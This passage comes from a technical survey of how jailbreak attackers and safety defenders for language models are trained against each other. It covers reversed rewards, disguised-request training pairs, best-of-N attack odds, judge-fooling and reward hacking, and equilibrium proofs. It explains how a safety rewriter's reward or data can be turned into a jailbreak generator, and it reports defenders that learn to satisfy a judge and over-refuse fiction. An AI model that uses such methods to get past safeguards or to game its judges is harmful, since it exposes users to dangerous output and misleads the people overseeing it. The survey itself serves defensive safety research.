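Keeping the quality term unchanged may not be enough either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that most reward models used in safety training score harmfulness and helpfulness together. Such a model would already give B a lower quality score for being dangerous, which would partly cancel the reversed safety term. An attacker's reward therefore needs a measure of usefulness that does not penalize harm. In general, turning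 a rewriter's reward into an attacker's means reversing the safety term and keeping or rebuilding the others.

### The rewards that researchers give attackers and defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues reverse a score that already takes usefulness into account. Their judge's score for the attacker, A, measures how far an answer satisfies the harmful request, and is high only if the answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed. A reply like C in the table would score low. On the same requests, the defender's reward is 1 − A. The researchers describe the two models as coupled through A "with opposing signs", and compare them to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake data and another learns to detect it.

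The attacker also earns a score for its own prompt, based partly on whether the prompt is coherent and still pursues the original request. The defender's reward has no such score. The trainer normalises each score within the group before adding them up, so the part that comes from A is still exactly reversed, but the total is not.

Reversing an attacker's reward to train a defender causes the same problem. Suppose the attacker's reward, A, is simplified to quality multiplied by 1 − safety, and the defender's reward is 1 minus the result. Rewordings A, B and C in the table then earn the attacker 0.09, 0.64 and 0.09, and the defender 0.91, 0.36 and 0.91. The defender's reward is correctly lower for B, but it is the same for a clear, safe reply as for a garbled, abusive one. A defender that refused everything would also score well. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore give the defender a separate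 helpfulness reward on harmless requests, using the same criteria as the attacker's reward but without the harm criterion. They also set the defender's reward to zero when it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which would otherwise be an easy way to get past the judge.

Three other systems negate the defender's safety reward as a whole. In Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, and in Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, a later study that builds on it, the defender's reward is the sum of two verdicts from a safety classifier:

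R(defender) = harm term + refusal term

The harm term is positive if the answer is safe and negative if it isn't. The refusal term is positive if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative if it does the opposite. The attacker's reward in DACE is

R(attacker) = −R(defender) + format term + diversity term

The format term checks that the attacker's output follows a set layout, which separates its private reasoning from the prompt that the defender sees. The diversity term, which MAGIC lacks, favours kinds of attack that have been rare so far. Yu and colleagues point out that the verdicts alone would form a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that the two extra terms make it a general-sum game. Liu and colleagues negate the same two verdicts, but apply the format term to both sides. Their attacker also earns a reward for faithfulness,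 which requires that rewording a request not change whether it is harmful.

Negating the whole reward is workable here because the defender's reward, like Kaneko and colleagues', contains only yes-or-no verdicts with definite opposites and no general measure of quality. One odd consequence is that the attacker earns reward when the defender refuses a harmless request. This is useful for training because it teaches the defender not to refuse everything, but it doesn't help someone seeking dangerous information.

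Paulus and colleagues object to negating the reward even in this form. They argue that it makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer. They predict that a defender trained this way will not be robust.

The objection has some force against the two verdicts. Suppose each verdict adds or subtracts one point. On a harmful request, the attacker receives −2 for a refusal and +2 for an unsafe answer. Gibberish would probably count as safe but not as a refusal, so the attacker would receive 0. An attacker that cannot yet obtain harmful answers would therefore gain by provoking gibberish instead of refusals.

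Paulus and colleagues remedy this by swapping two judges instead of changing the sign of the reward. One judge picks the more compliant answer, and the other picks the better deflection, a reply that offers safe information close to what the user asked for. The defender is rewarded for complying with harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones. With the judges swapped, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish does well with neither judge, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A third judge checks that the reworded request keeps its original meaning, and a rewording that fails this check never ranks above one that passes.

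| Work | How the two rewards are opposed | Extra terms for the attacker | Extra terms for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A against 1 − A, on harmful requests | Quality of the prompt; for reasoning models, quality of the reasoning | Helpfulness on harmless requests |
| Liu and colleagues | Harm and refusal verdicts negated | Format, faithfulness | Format |
| Wen and colleagues | Harm and refusal verdicts negated | Format | None |
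| Yu and colleagues | Harm and refusal verdicts negated | Format, diversity | None |
| Paulus and colleagues | Rewards for harmful and harmless requests exchanged | Faithfulness | None |

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) converts one judge's score, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for complete compliance, into complementary rewards for attack and defence. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's system for training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. They call the system's rewards "typically asymmetric", since the attacker only has to succeed while the defender must both resist and finish its original task.

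These systems are an imperfect comparison for a safety rewriter because the defender in all of them is the model that answers. The attacker learns from groups of different prompts for one request, while the defender learns from groups of different answers to one prompt. The two therefore never learn from the same group of outputs, even if their scores for a single exchange are exact opposites. A safety rewriter and a jailbreak generator both write rewordings, so the algebra of reversed advantages fits them more closely than it fits the systems researchers have trained.

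### Pairs of requests that work in both directions

A reversed reward can only make the starting model's existing outputs more or less likely, which is an obstacle when training an attacker. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refused when told to reword harmful requests. They therefore gave their attacker supervised training before training it with the reward, as Kaneko and colleagues did with their rewriter.

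The supervised stages are reversals of each other as well. Both use pairs of requests, one plain and one disguised, with the same meaning. Kaneko and colleagues train their rewriter to minimise

−log π(plain | disguised)

which makes the plain request more probable when the model sees the disguised one. Wen and colleagues train their attacker to minimise

−log π(disguised | plain)

The loss is the same, with the input and output swapped. It therefore seems that pairs collected for a safety rewriter could also help train a jailbreak generator, and that pairs from red teaming could help train a rewriter. This is an inference from the two objectives, since neither team trained models in both directions on the same pairs.

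If the inference is right, the training pairs may matter more than the reversed reward. Collecting good pairs takes more work than changing a sign, and the textbook calls data the largest factor in whether this kind of training succeeds.

The two directions are probably not equally easy to learn. A disguised request has roughly one plain meaning, but a plain request has many possible disguises. The public collection that Wen and colleagues used has 20 disguised versions of each of its 440 plain harmful requests. A rewriter succeeds if it recovers the plain request, but a generator may produce a plausible disguise and still fail because the target recognises it. Supervised training on reversed pairs teaches a model to imitate the disguises in the collection, but it still needs a reward to learn which of them work on a given target or to discover new ones.

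The symmetry also depends on what the training pairs contain. Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary prompts and improved versions, and reversing those pairs would only teach a model to write vaguer prompts. Wu and colleagues trained their image rewriter on offensive prompts and cleaned-up versions. Reversing those pairs would teach a model to add offensive content openly, which an image generator's safeguards are designed to catch. Only pairs that preserve the harmful meaning and change the disguise, like those of Kaneko and colleagues, would help much in building a jailbreak generator.

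Such pairs can be useful to an attacker even without training. Kaneko and colleagues produced their disguised requests by running existing jailbreak methods against target models that had no added defence. The disguised requests are therefore attacks optimised against particular models, and anyone who has the data can try them on those models directly.

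## What differs between the two besides the sign?

A safety rewriter and a jailbreak generator have different jobs even when their rewards are exact opposites. The generator needs to succeed only once, while the rewriter must work every time and also handle harmless requests. They also differ in which models can do the work, how easy their results are to score, and what they can observe of the target model. Much of the evidence comes from systems in which the target model itself is the defender, but most of it should apply to rewriters too.

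### One success is enough for an attacker

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try succeeds with a probability p of 1 percent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To keep that chance below 5 percent, a defence would have to lower p to about one in 2,000. Halving p only doubles the number of tries an attacker needs.

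A model that refuses a request once may still answer it on another try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The paper recorded no successes with one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, its strictest judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 percent.

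The formula assumes that every try has the same odds, but some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1 percent per try, but 100 tries now succeed for only 43 percent of requests, and no number of tries can raise that above 50 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found wide differences of this kind in data from jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over all requests shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries, because a few very resistant requests account for most of the remaining failures.

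Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the result of a long attack from a short test of n tries:

failure rate at N ≈ failure rate at n · (n/N)^α

A lower α means that more requests are very resistant. If 40 percent of requests survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16 percent survive 1,000 tries. Almost none would if every request had the same odds of being broken on each try. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, though the odds also vary between requests in its own model.

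Single-try tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues found that simple random changes to a request's text did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The independence assumption also failed when Yu and colleagues tested their trained defender with ten attack plans per request, each spread over several turns of conversation. Overall, 37.5 percent of the plans worked. If the plans were independent, at least one of the ten would work for 99.1 percent of requests at that rate, but at least one worked for only 79.1 percent. Differences between requests or similarities among the plans could explain the gap. Before training, 50.7 percent of plans had worked, and at least one had worked for 94.9 percent of requests. Training therefore cut the success rate of single plans by about a quarter, but reduced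 the share of requests for which at least one plan worked by only a sixth.

An attacker that learns from each refusal breaks the assumption in the other direction, because its later tries have better odds than its earlier ones. But a commercial service can limit how many tries anyone gets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

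### Only the rewriter has to handle harmless requests

A safety rewriter must avoid making the target model refuse harmless requests, a requirement that a jailbreak generator doesn't have. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a rewriter that caused the model to refuse 1 percent of the harmless ones would block nearly 10,000 legitimate requests, about ten times the number of harmful ones. The rewriter's task is also harder because a well-disguised harmful request looks harmless, so the rewriter must produce opposite results for similar-looking inputs.

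In *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternate between training an attacker and a defender, a model that answers questions about images. They normally stop when the defender refuses 5 percent of a set of harmless inputs. Without that check, refusals on a benchmark of ordinary exam questions rose from 0.8 to 13.3 percent, with no added protection. The attack success rate stayed at 0.6 percent on one safety benchmark and rose from 3.0 to 3.2 percent on another.

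### Most models make poor attackers

Because safety-trained models often refuse to reword harmful requests, Wen and colleagues prepared their attacker before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues did the same and measured the benefit. Against four models it had not trained with, their prepared attacker succeeded 68 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent for an attacker that skipped the preparation and 33 percent for the untrained model. In the same test, however, Wen and colleagues' prepared attacker ended up far weaker than its unprepared version.

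Removing a model's refusals is evidently not enough to make it good at getting past another model's safeguards. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models that no longer refuse anything against GPT-4.1, the models succeeded on 11 to 55 percent of requests, compared with 70 to 91 percent for attackers trained for the job. An unrestricted version of Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse than the ordinary version given the same instructions, with 55 percent against 60 on one benchmark. The researchers caution that most of the models they tested were fairly small.

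A rewriter is easier to start training, because safety training does little to make a model refuse to make a prompt clearer or safer. Defenders in general also learn faster at first. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both sides from scratch, the defender dominated, since blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. But this early advantage can leave the finished defender more vulnerable. When Dai and colleagues omitted the preparatory stage for both models, attacks on the finished defender succeeded 9.3 percent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 0.6 percent when the stage was included.

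### Defenders can learn from labels

Dai and colleagues use a judge to reward their attacker but not their defender. Each of the defender's training inputs has a label that records whether the model should refuse it. A program looks for stock refusal phrases in the answer and gives a reward of 1 if the behaviour matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker writes new questions, which have no labels, so its reward depends on whether Llama Guard 3 classifies the defender's answer as unsafe.

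The rule takes little compute and always scores the same answer the same way. It works because refusals are easy to recognise, whereas deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. After three rounds of training, attack success on four safety benchmarks fell from 14–67 percent to 0–3 percent. A rewriter can use labels in the same way, as Kaneko and colleagues do when they choose a reward based on whether the input is harmful.

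The judge still affects the defender indirectly. A question from the attacker enters the defender's training data only if the judge labels at least half of the defender's answers to it unsafe. If the judge mislabeled harmless answers as unsafe, the defender would presumably learn to refuse harmless questions.

### Each side exploits the judge's mistakes differently

When a judge supplies the reward, a defender is rewarded for harmful answers that the judge passes as safe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. In a test against human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one.

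They then trained two open models with 1 minus that probability as the reward for answers to harmful requests. In all 11 runs, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became rarer. But in most runs they declined more slowly than the harmful answers Jev could detect, so they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a yes-or-no reward instead, the harmful answers that Jev missed became more common in both runs. A likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward is the same for an answer that barely passes as for one that is clearly safe.

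These trends depend on a second automated judge, which may miss some of the same answers as the first. Lee and colleagues found that judges often miss the same answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 answers that Jev had missed, compared with about three expected if their mistakes were independent. Human annotators confirmed ten further misses after training, and no other language model used as a judge caught more than one of them. Training with the probability reward still helped. Combined with a reward for helpfulness, it cut the attack success rate on Llama from 28.7 percent to 3.3 percent or less.

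A defender can also satisfy a safety judge by being unhelpful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts short, formulaic refusals and safe-looking but unhelpful answers as exploiting the reward.

An attacker gains from the opposite mistake, in which the judge scores a useless answer as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96 percent when measured by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when measured by a judge that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. One model had simply translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 answers.

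Repeated tries make this problem worse because the judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of refusals, an attacker that receives 100 refusals has a 63 percent chance of recording at least one false success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human annotators checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. False alarms had inflated the success rates of many attacks, especially one that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The study also reports that four widely used judges did little better than chance. These judges would probably do better on a full set of answers, because the study's sample contains only answers that another judge had flagged, which leaves out most of the easy refusals.

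Training can reinforce such false successes. When Dai and colleagues stopped monitoring the variety of their attacker's questions, the attacker earned high rewards with weak, repetitive ones. The defender trained on those questions failed against 9.1 percent of attacks on one benchmark, up from 0.6 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a check for attackers that answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target.

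Once the systems are in use, judge errors probably do more harm to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker who wants the information can read the answer and discard it if the judge wrongly counted it as a success, but a company cannot read every answer its model gives, so it may never notice the harmful ones that its judge misses.

### What each side sees of the target model

An attacker can learn only from what the target model reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, describe the cost of an attack in terms of information theory. Each reply tells the attacker something about a property it cannot observe directly, such as whether a request will get past the safeguards. If I is the average information per query, measured in bits, and ε is the probability of error the attacker will accept, they give the minimum number of queries as

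N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For an error ε of 1 percent, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6, so an attacker needs roughly 660 queries if each one leaks 0.01 bits, and 66 if each leaks 0.1 bits.

When each reply reveals a lot, the bound cannot hold exactly. For example, a single reply that settles a yes-or-no property carries one bit and leaves no error, but the formula would require at least seven such replies. It is safer to read the bound as describing how the number of replies needed changes when each one reveals little.

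Experiments on seven models support that reading. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies needed about a thousand queries with access to only the answers, about a hundred with access to the probabilities the model assigned to its words as well, and a few dozen with access to its reasoning. Attacks that paraphrased requests without using the replies needed far more queries and did not follow the rule. A jailbreak counted as successful if a safety classifier flagged the answer, so the successes may include some useless answers.

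The model's provider decides how much to reveal and can hide the reasoning and the probabilities. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making answers less random also reduces how much information leaks, but makes the answers less varied. The provider itself can see the model's internals and everyone's queries. A company that puts a rewriter in front of someone else's model sees no more of that model than an attacker does. But it sees the attacker's prompts, while the attacker may not see the reworded versions.

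### Which differences favour attack, and which favour defence

The attacker has an advantage because it needs only one success and has no harmless users to serve. Judge errors probably favour it too. The defender benefits from usable labels, the lack of ready-made attackers, and control over what the target reveals.

The attacker's advantages are more durable. Once someone has turned a model that tends to refuse into a capable attacker, anyone who obtains it can skip that work. An attacker can also move second and train against a finished defence. Query limits and hidden reasoning protect a model only while it stays on its provider's servers. If the weights are public, an attacker can run the model privately, try as often as the hardware allows and read every output probability.

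## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

Co-training rewards the defender for raising a judge's score and the attacker for lowering the same score, usually with some extra terms in each reward. Each update to one model changes the other's task, so the defender trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses instead of a fixed list of old attacks. The defender is again the model that answers, not a rewriter in front of it.

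### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same model as attacker and defender, with a different instruction for each role. The attacker rewords a request, and the defender answers the reworded version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Half of the requests are harmless, and the attacker's task with these is to make them look dangerous enough for the defender to refuse. The defender also receives half of all requests in their original wording.

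To train the same weights on opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues compare attacks only with other attacks and answers only with other answers, which they found critical. If the defender were winning nine rounds in ten and the trainer compared all outputs with a single average, nearly everything the defender wrote would look good and nearly everything the attacker wrote would look bad, regardless of quality.

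Co-training Qwen2.5-14B cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark from 74 to 37 percent. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of requests cut it only to 51 percent. The co-trained model still answered 96 percent of XSTest's 250 questions that sound dangerous but are safe. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of ordinary answers, rose from 36.9 to 38.1 percent.

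To protect that quality, the researchers mixed in ordinary answers from the original model during training. Without those answers, attack success fell further, to 27 percent, but the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 21.0.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the game. Let r(p′, y) be the reward for answering prompt p′ with y. It is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, and a bare refusal earns exactly 0. The defender tries to maximise the average reward and the attacker tries to minimise it:

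min over attackers, max over defenders: E[ r(p′, y) ]

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. By the theorem, the defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt p₀. An attacker that sent p₀ every time would hold the defender's average reward to −1. Since the attacker can't do better by switching, it must already be holding the defender to −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies are not at equilibrium.

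The argument would also apply to a safety rewriter. Instead of refusing, the rewriter could replace every input with a fixed harmless sentence, which the target model would answer safely.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually draw their answers at random. For random answers, the proof shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers a prompt well nine times in ten, earning 0.5, and unsafely once in ten, earning −1. Its average reward is 0.35. If the attacker already holds the defender to 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the equilibrium can include the flaw. Someone who sent the prompt ten times would still have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

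Wen and colleagues close this gap in MAGIC with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect. The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so they treat the game as sequential and require the defender's policy to be optimal for every prompt, even those the attacker would not send. If an unsafe answer had any probability, the defender could gain by refusing instead, so every answer it might give is safe.

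### How far the assumptions hold

"Safe" in both theorems means safe according to the reward. If the judge passes a harmful answer, the theorems count it as safe too.

The rewards used in training also differ from the one in the proof. Liu and colleagues add up verdicts on harm and refusal, and the refusal verdict depends on whether the judge considers the prompt harmful. Suppose each verdict adds or subtracts one point, and a disguise leads the judge to label a harmful prompt harmless. An unsafe answer then loses a point for harm and gains one for not refusing, for a total of 0. A refusal also totals 0, because it gains a point for being safe and loses one for refusing a prompt labelled harmless. A safe answer that isn't a refusal would score highest, but the reward no longer favors refusing over complying.

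A language model can always refuse everything, but that conflicts with the aim of being useful. To connect the theorem to their training, Liu and colleagues treat the extra requirements as limits on the allowed policies. One of these limits forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything defender that the proof relies on. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace it, but the proof would then depend on the defender being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the hard part of the problem.

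The largest gap is that the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their defender's answers were harmless nearly 100 percent of the time against its own attacker, but other people's disguised requests still succeeded 37 percent of the time on the 14-billion-parameter model. At an equilibrium with a correct judge, none of these requests would have succeeded. The attacker had stopped finding successful attacks even though some still existed.

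The first theorem also does not guarantee a useful model. Suppose the attacker always sends the same harmful request, no answer to it earns more reward than a refusal, and the defender refuses everything. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection excludes it if helpful answers to harmless prompts earn more reward than refusals.

### Separate attackers and defenders

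Later systems mostly use separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues, who built AdvGame, argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues object to sharing one model because the opposite goals pull its parameters in conflicting directions.

AdvGame, from December 2025, has its judge compare outputs in pairs because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

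L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred output and l is the other one. The current model's probabilities are given by π and the starting model's by π₀. The parameter β sets how close the model stays to its starting point, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes w more likely relative to l.

Separating the models accounts for only part of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues tested a two-model version that kept numerical scores and GRPO. On the benchmark HarmBench, attacks on this version succeeded 14.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for Self-RedTeam and 4.7 percent for the full AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, the three figures were 22.3, 41.1 and 8.5 percent. Generating training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model, as AdvGame does,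 mattered even more. Using only the latest versions raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5 to 49.5 percent.

Paulus and colleagues also found GRPO unstable in this setting, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable in their system, AdvGRPO (June 2026), which alternates between updating the attacker and the defender, ten steps at a time. Training remained stable when they removed its main components one at a time, so none of those components alone explains the disagreement. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning or better rewards might have helped their version.

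*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different difficulty with GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of answers. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, refused almost every plain harmful request and answered almost every successful rewording, so the answers in most groups differed too little to learn much from. After GRPO, it refused 48 percent of the rewordings it had previously answered. The researchers then sampled many answers to each rewording, kept the best refusal, and used these refusals, mixed with harmless examples, for supervised training. Where the model never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

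They measured the results with StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as 0 and a specific, convincing harmful answer as high as 1. On five kinds of attack absent from training, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44 percent of the safe questions in XSTest. In other papers, the same model without this training answers 84 to 92 percent. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

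Most of the wrong refusals concerned fiction, games and figures of speech. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals as necessary to block disguised attacks that use the same framing. That may suit some services, but not one for novelists. Their main results also come from a single cycle, in which the attacker faced only the original defender. By the third cycle, the average score had fallen by 76 percent.

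### What the defenders gain and lose

Four of the systems with separate models, including DACE, the extension of MAGIC by Yu and colleagues, used Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, so their results can be roughly compared. HarmBench here means harmful requests combined with existing jailbreaks, DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that users shared online, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages, shown before and after training.

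| Measure | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 18.8 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 2.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 70.1 → 6.8 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 → 10.3 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 32.7 → 0.6 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 99.2 → 99.4 |
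| Safe XSTest questions answered | 82.4 → 81.2 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
| MMLU score | 71.8 → 71.8 | 73.3 → 73.5 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 73.3 → 73.5 |

The starting figures differ because the papers use different judges and test procedures, so only the change within each column is meaningful. In every column, attack success falls sharply, general knowledge is unaffected, and refusals of harmless requests rise a little or not at all.

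The lowest figures probably overstate the protection. Wen et al. and Yu et al. scored these tests with Qwen3Guard, the same judge that supplied the training reward. Both groups also report how Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o rated answers to HarmBench's 320 plain requests. Before training, each judge rated about 25 percent of the answers unsafe. After DACE training, Qwen3Guard rated 0.9 percent unsafe and GPT-4o rated 12.2 percent unsafe. For MAGIC, the figures were 1.9 and 13.4 percent. The two defenders seem to have learned partly to avoid harm and partly to produce answers that Qwen3Guard rates as safe, though differences between the two test procedures could also contribute to the gap.

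Fresh attacks also succeed more often than stored ones. Yu and colleagues ran five automated attack methods against the DACE defender, with GPT-4o as judge. The defender gave unsafe answers to 10 to 43 percent of requests, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the untrained model.

Some other models lost more helpfulness. AdvGame reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 99 to 70 percent. MAGIC cut the AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen2.5-14B from 38.1 to 31.0 percent, while DACE raised it to 41.5. Self-RedTeam's hidden reasoning also had a larger effect on Llama. Without it, the trained Llama model answered 53 percent of harmless WildJailbreak requests instead of 94 percent.

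Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training three times, and attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8 percent with a standard deviation of 5.4. When they started with an untrained attacker, the average rose to 32.1 and the standard deviation to 16.9. Many of the other papers' results come from single runs, so differences of a few points between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

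The strength of the attacker affects both safety and refusals. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion one, AdvGRPO's defender was safer on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 21.2 percent of the time instead of 31.7 percent. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 88.8 percent instead of 95.6 percent.

### Attackers that settle on a few patterns

Once one kind of attack succeeds more often than the rest, the attacker produces it more and tries the others less, so it has fewer chances to learn that any of them might work. The defender then trains on a narrow range of attacks.

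Co-training was supposed to keep the attacker from relying on one attack, because a defender that learns to block that attack removes the reward for it. It does help. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent.

But training against a changing defender does not always keep attacks varied. Yu and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of disguise. Late in training, MAGIC's attacker used 46 percent of the cells, while DACE's used 88 percent. The two attackers' prompts were almost equally varied in meaning by a standard measure of similarity, so an attacker can keep changing its wording while repeating the same combinations of harm and disguise.

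The usual measure of variety is entropy, which for 120 cells peaks at 4.79, when the attacker uses them all equally. Without its diversity reward, the DACE attacker ended at 2.49, equivalent to using about 12 cells equally. With the reward it reached 4.32, equivalent to about 75 cells. The reward also lowered attack success against the defender on WildJailbreak from 15.0 percent to 6.8 percent.

AdvGRPO has no such reward, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that its attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of strategies. They tried two recent remedies that keep the model's word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other stabilised that randomness but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest that the narrow attacks may explain why DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 24 percent of the time against their defender. They conclude that a remedy probably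 has to reward new strategies, as DACE does.

### Defenders that forget

When the attacker moves on to new attacks, the defender stops practising on the old ones and may lose its ability to stop them. Yu and colleagues define forgetting between an earlier time t₀ and a later time t as

F = average of [ success rate at t − success rate at t₀ ]

over attacks that succeeded at t₀. This definition misses some forgetting, because it starts from a moment when the attacks were working. If an attack succeeded 90 percent of the time at first, 5 percent after the defender learned to stop it, and 50 percent at the end, F is −40 points, although the defender forgot much of what it had learned.

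The researchers saved 4,000 attacks from around step 100 of training and replayed them against the final defender of the same run, after step 300. In the full system, 7.3 percent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 24.5 percent in a version that never practised on old attacks. Only 12.8 percent of attacks from around step 300 succeeded against that second version, so it defended better against recent attacks than old ones, which is the pattern forgetting would produce.

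The remedy is a replay pool. DACE stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into the defender's training, with 32 old attacks for every 64 new ones. For each stored attack it keeps two counts, s for tests in which the attack succeeded and f for tests in which it failed. It estimates the attack's current threat as

threat = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new entry begins with s = 1 and f = 0, so its threat is 2/3, or about 0.67. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are weaker evidence about a defender that has since changed. The entry now has s = 0.9 and f = 0, so its threat is 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. Suppose DACE then replays the attack and the defender writes four answers. If all four are safe, the attack fails, f becomes 1, and the threat falls to 1.9/3.9, or 0.49. If any answer is unsafe, the attack succeeds, s becomes 1.9, and the threat rises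 to 2.9/3.9, or 0.74.

DACE discards an entry when its threat is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. The entry in the example stays after one safe test because its counts add up to only 1.9. If the attack fails again in the same round, f becomes 2 and the threat falls to 1.9/4.9, or 0.39, so DACE removes the entry. Two safe tests are enough to discard a new attack, which is fewer than the paper's worst-case analysis gives. After that, testing against the pool can no longer show whether the defender has forgotten the attack.

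To choose which attacks to replay, DACE draws a random number for each attack from a Beta distribution and replays the attacks with the highest draws. The distribution covers the plausible values of the attack's threat and narrows as the attack is tested more. An attack tested only once or twice has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough to get it another test, even if its estimated threat is not among the highest.

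The pool works best when the attacks in it are varied. Adding a pool to a MAGIC-style system without the grid reduced attack success on WildJailbreak only from 19.8 to 17.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the pool from the complete DACE system raised attack success from 6.8 to 16.0 percent. The pool can preserve defences only against attacks that the system's own attacker has found.

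### Is a trained attacker always a by-product?

Co-training always gives developers an attacker as well as a defender. In Self-RedTeam, anyone who has the defender's weights also has the attacker's. In MAGIC, AdvGRPO and DACE, the attacker receives some training before the defender's training begins, so it is an input to co-training as well as a product of it.

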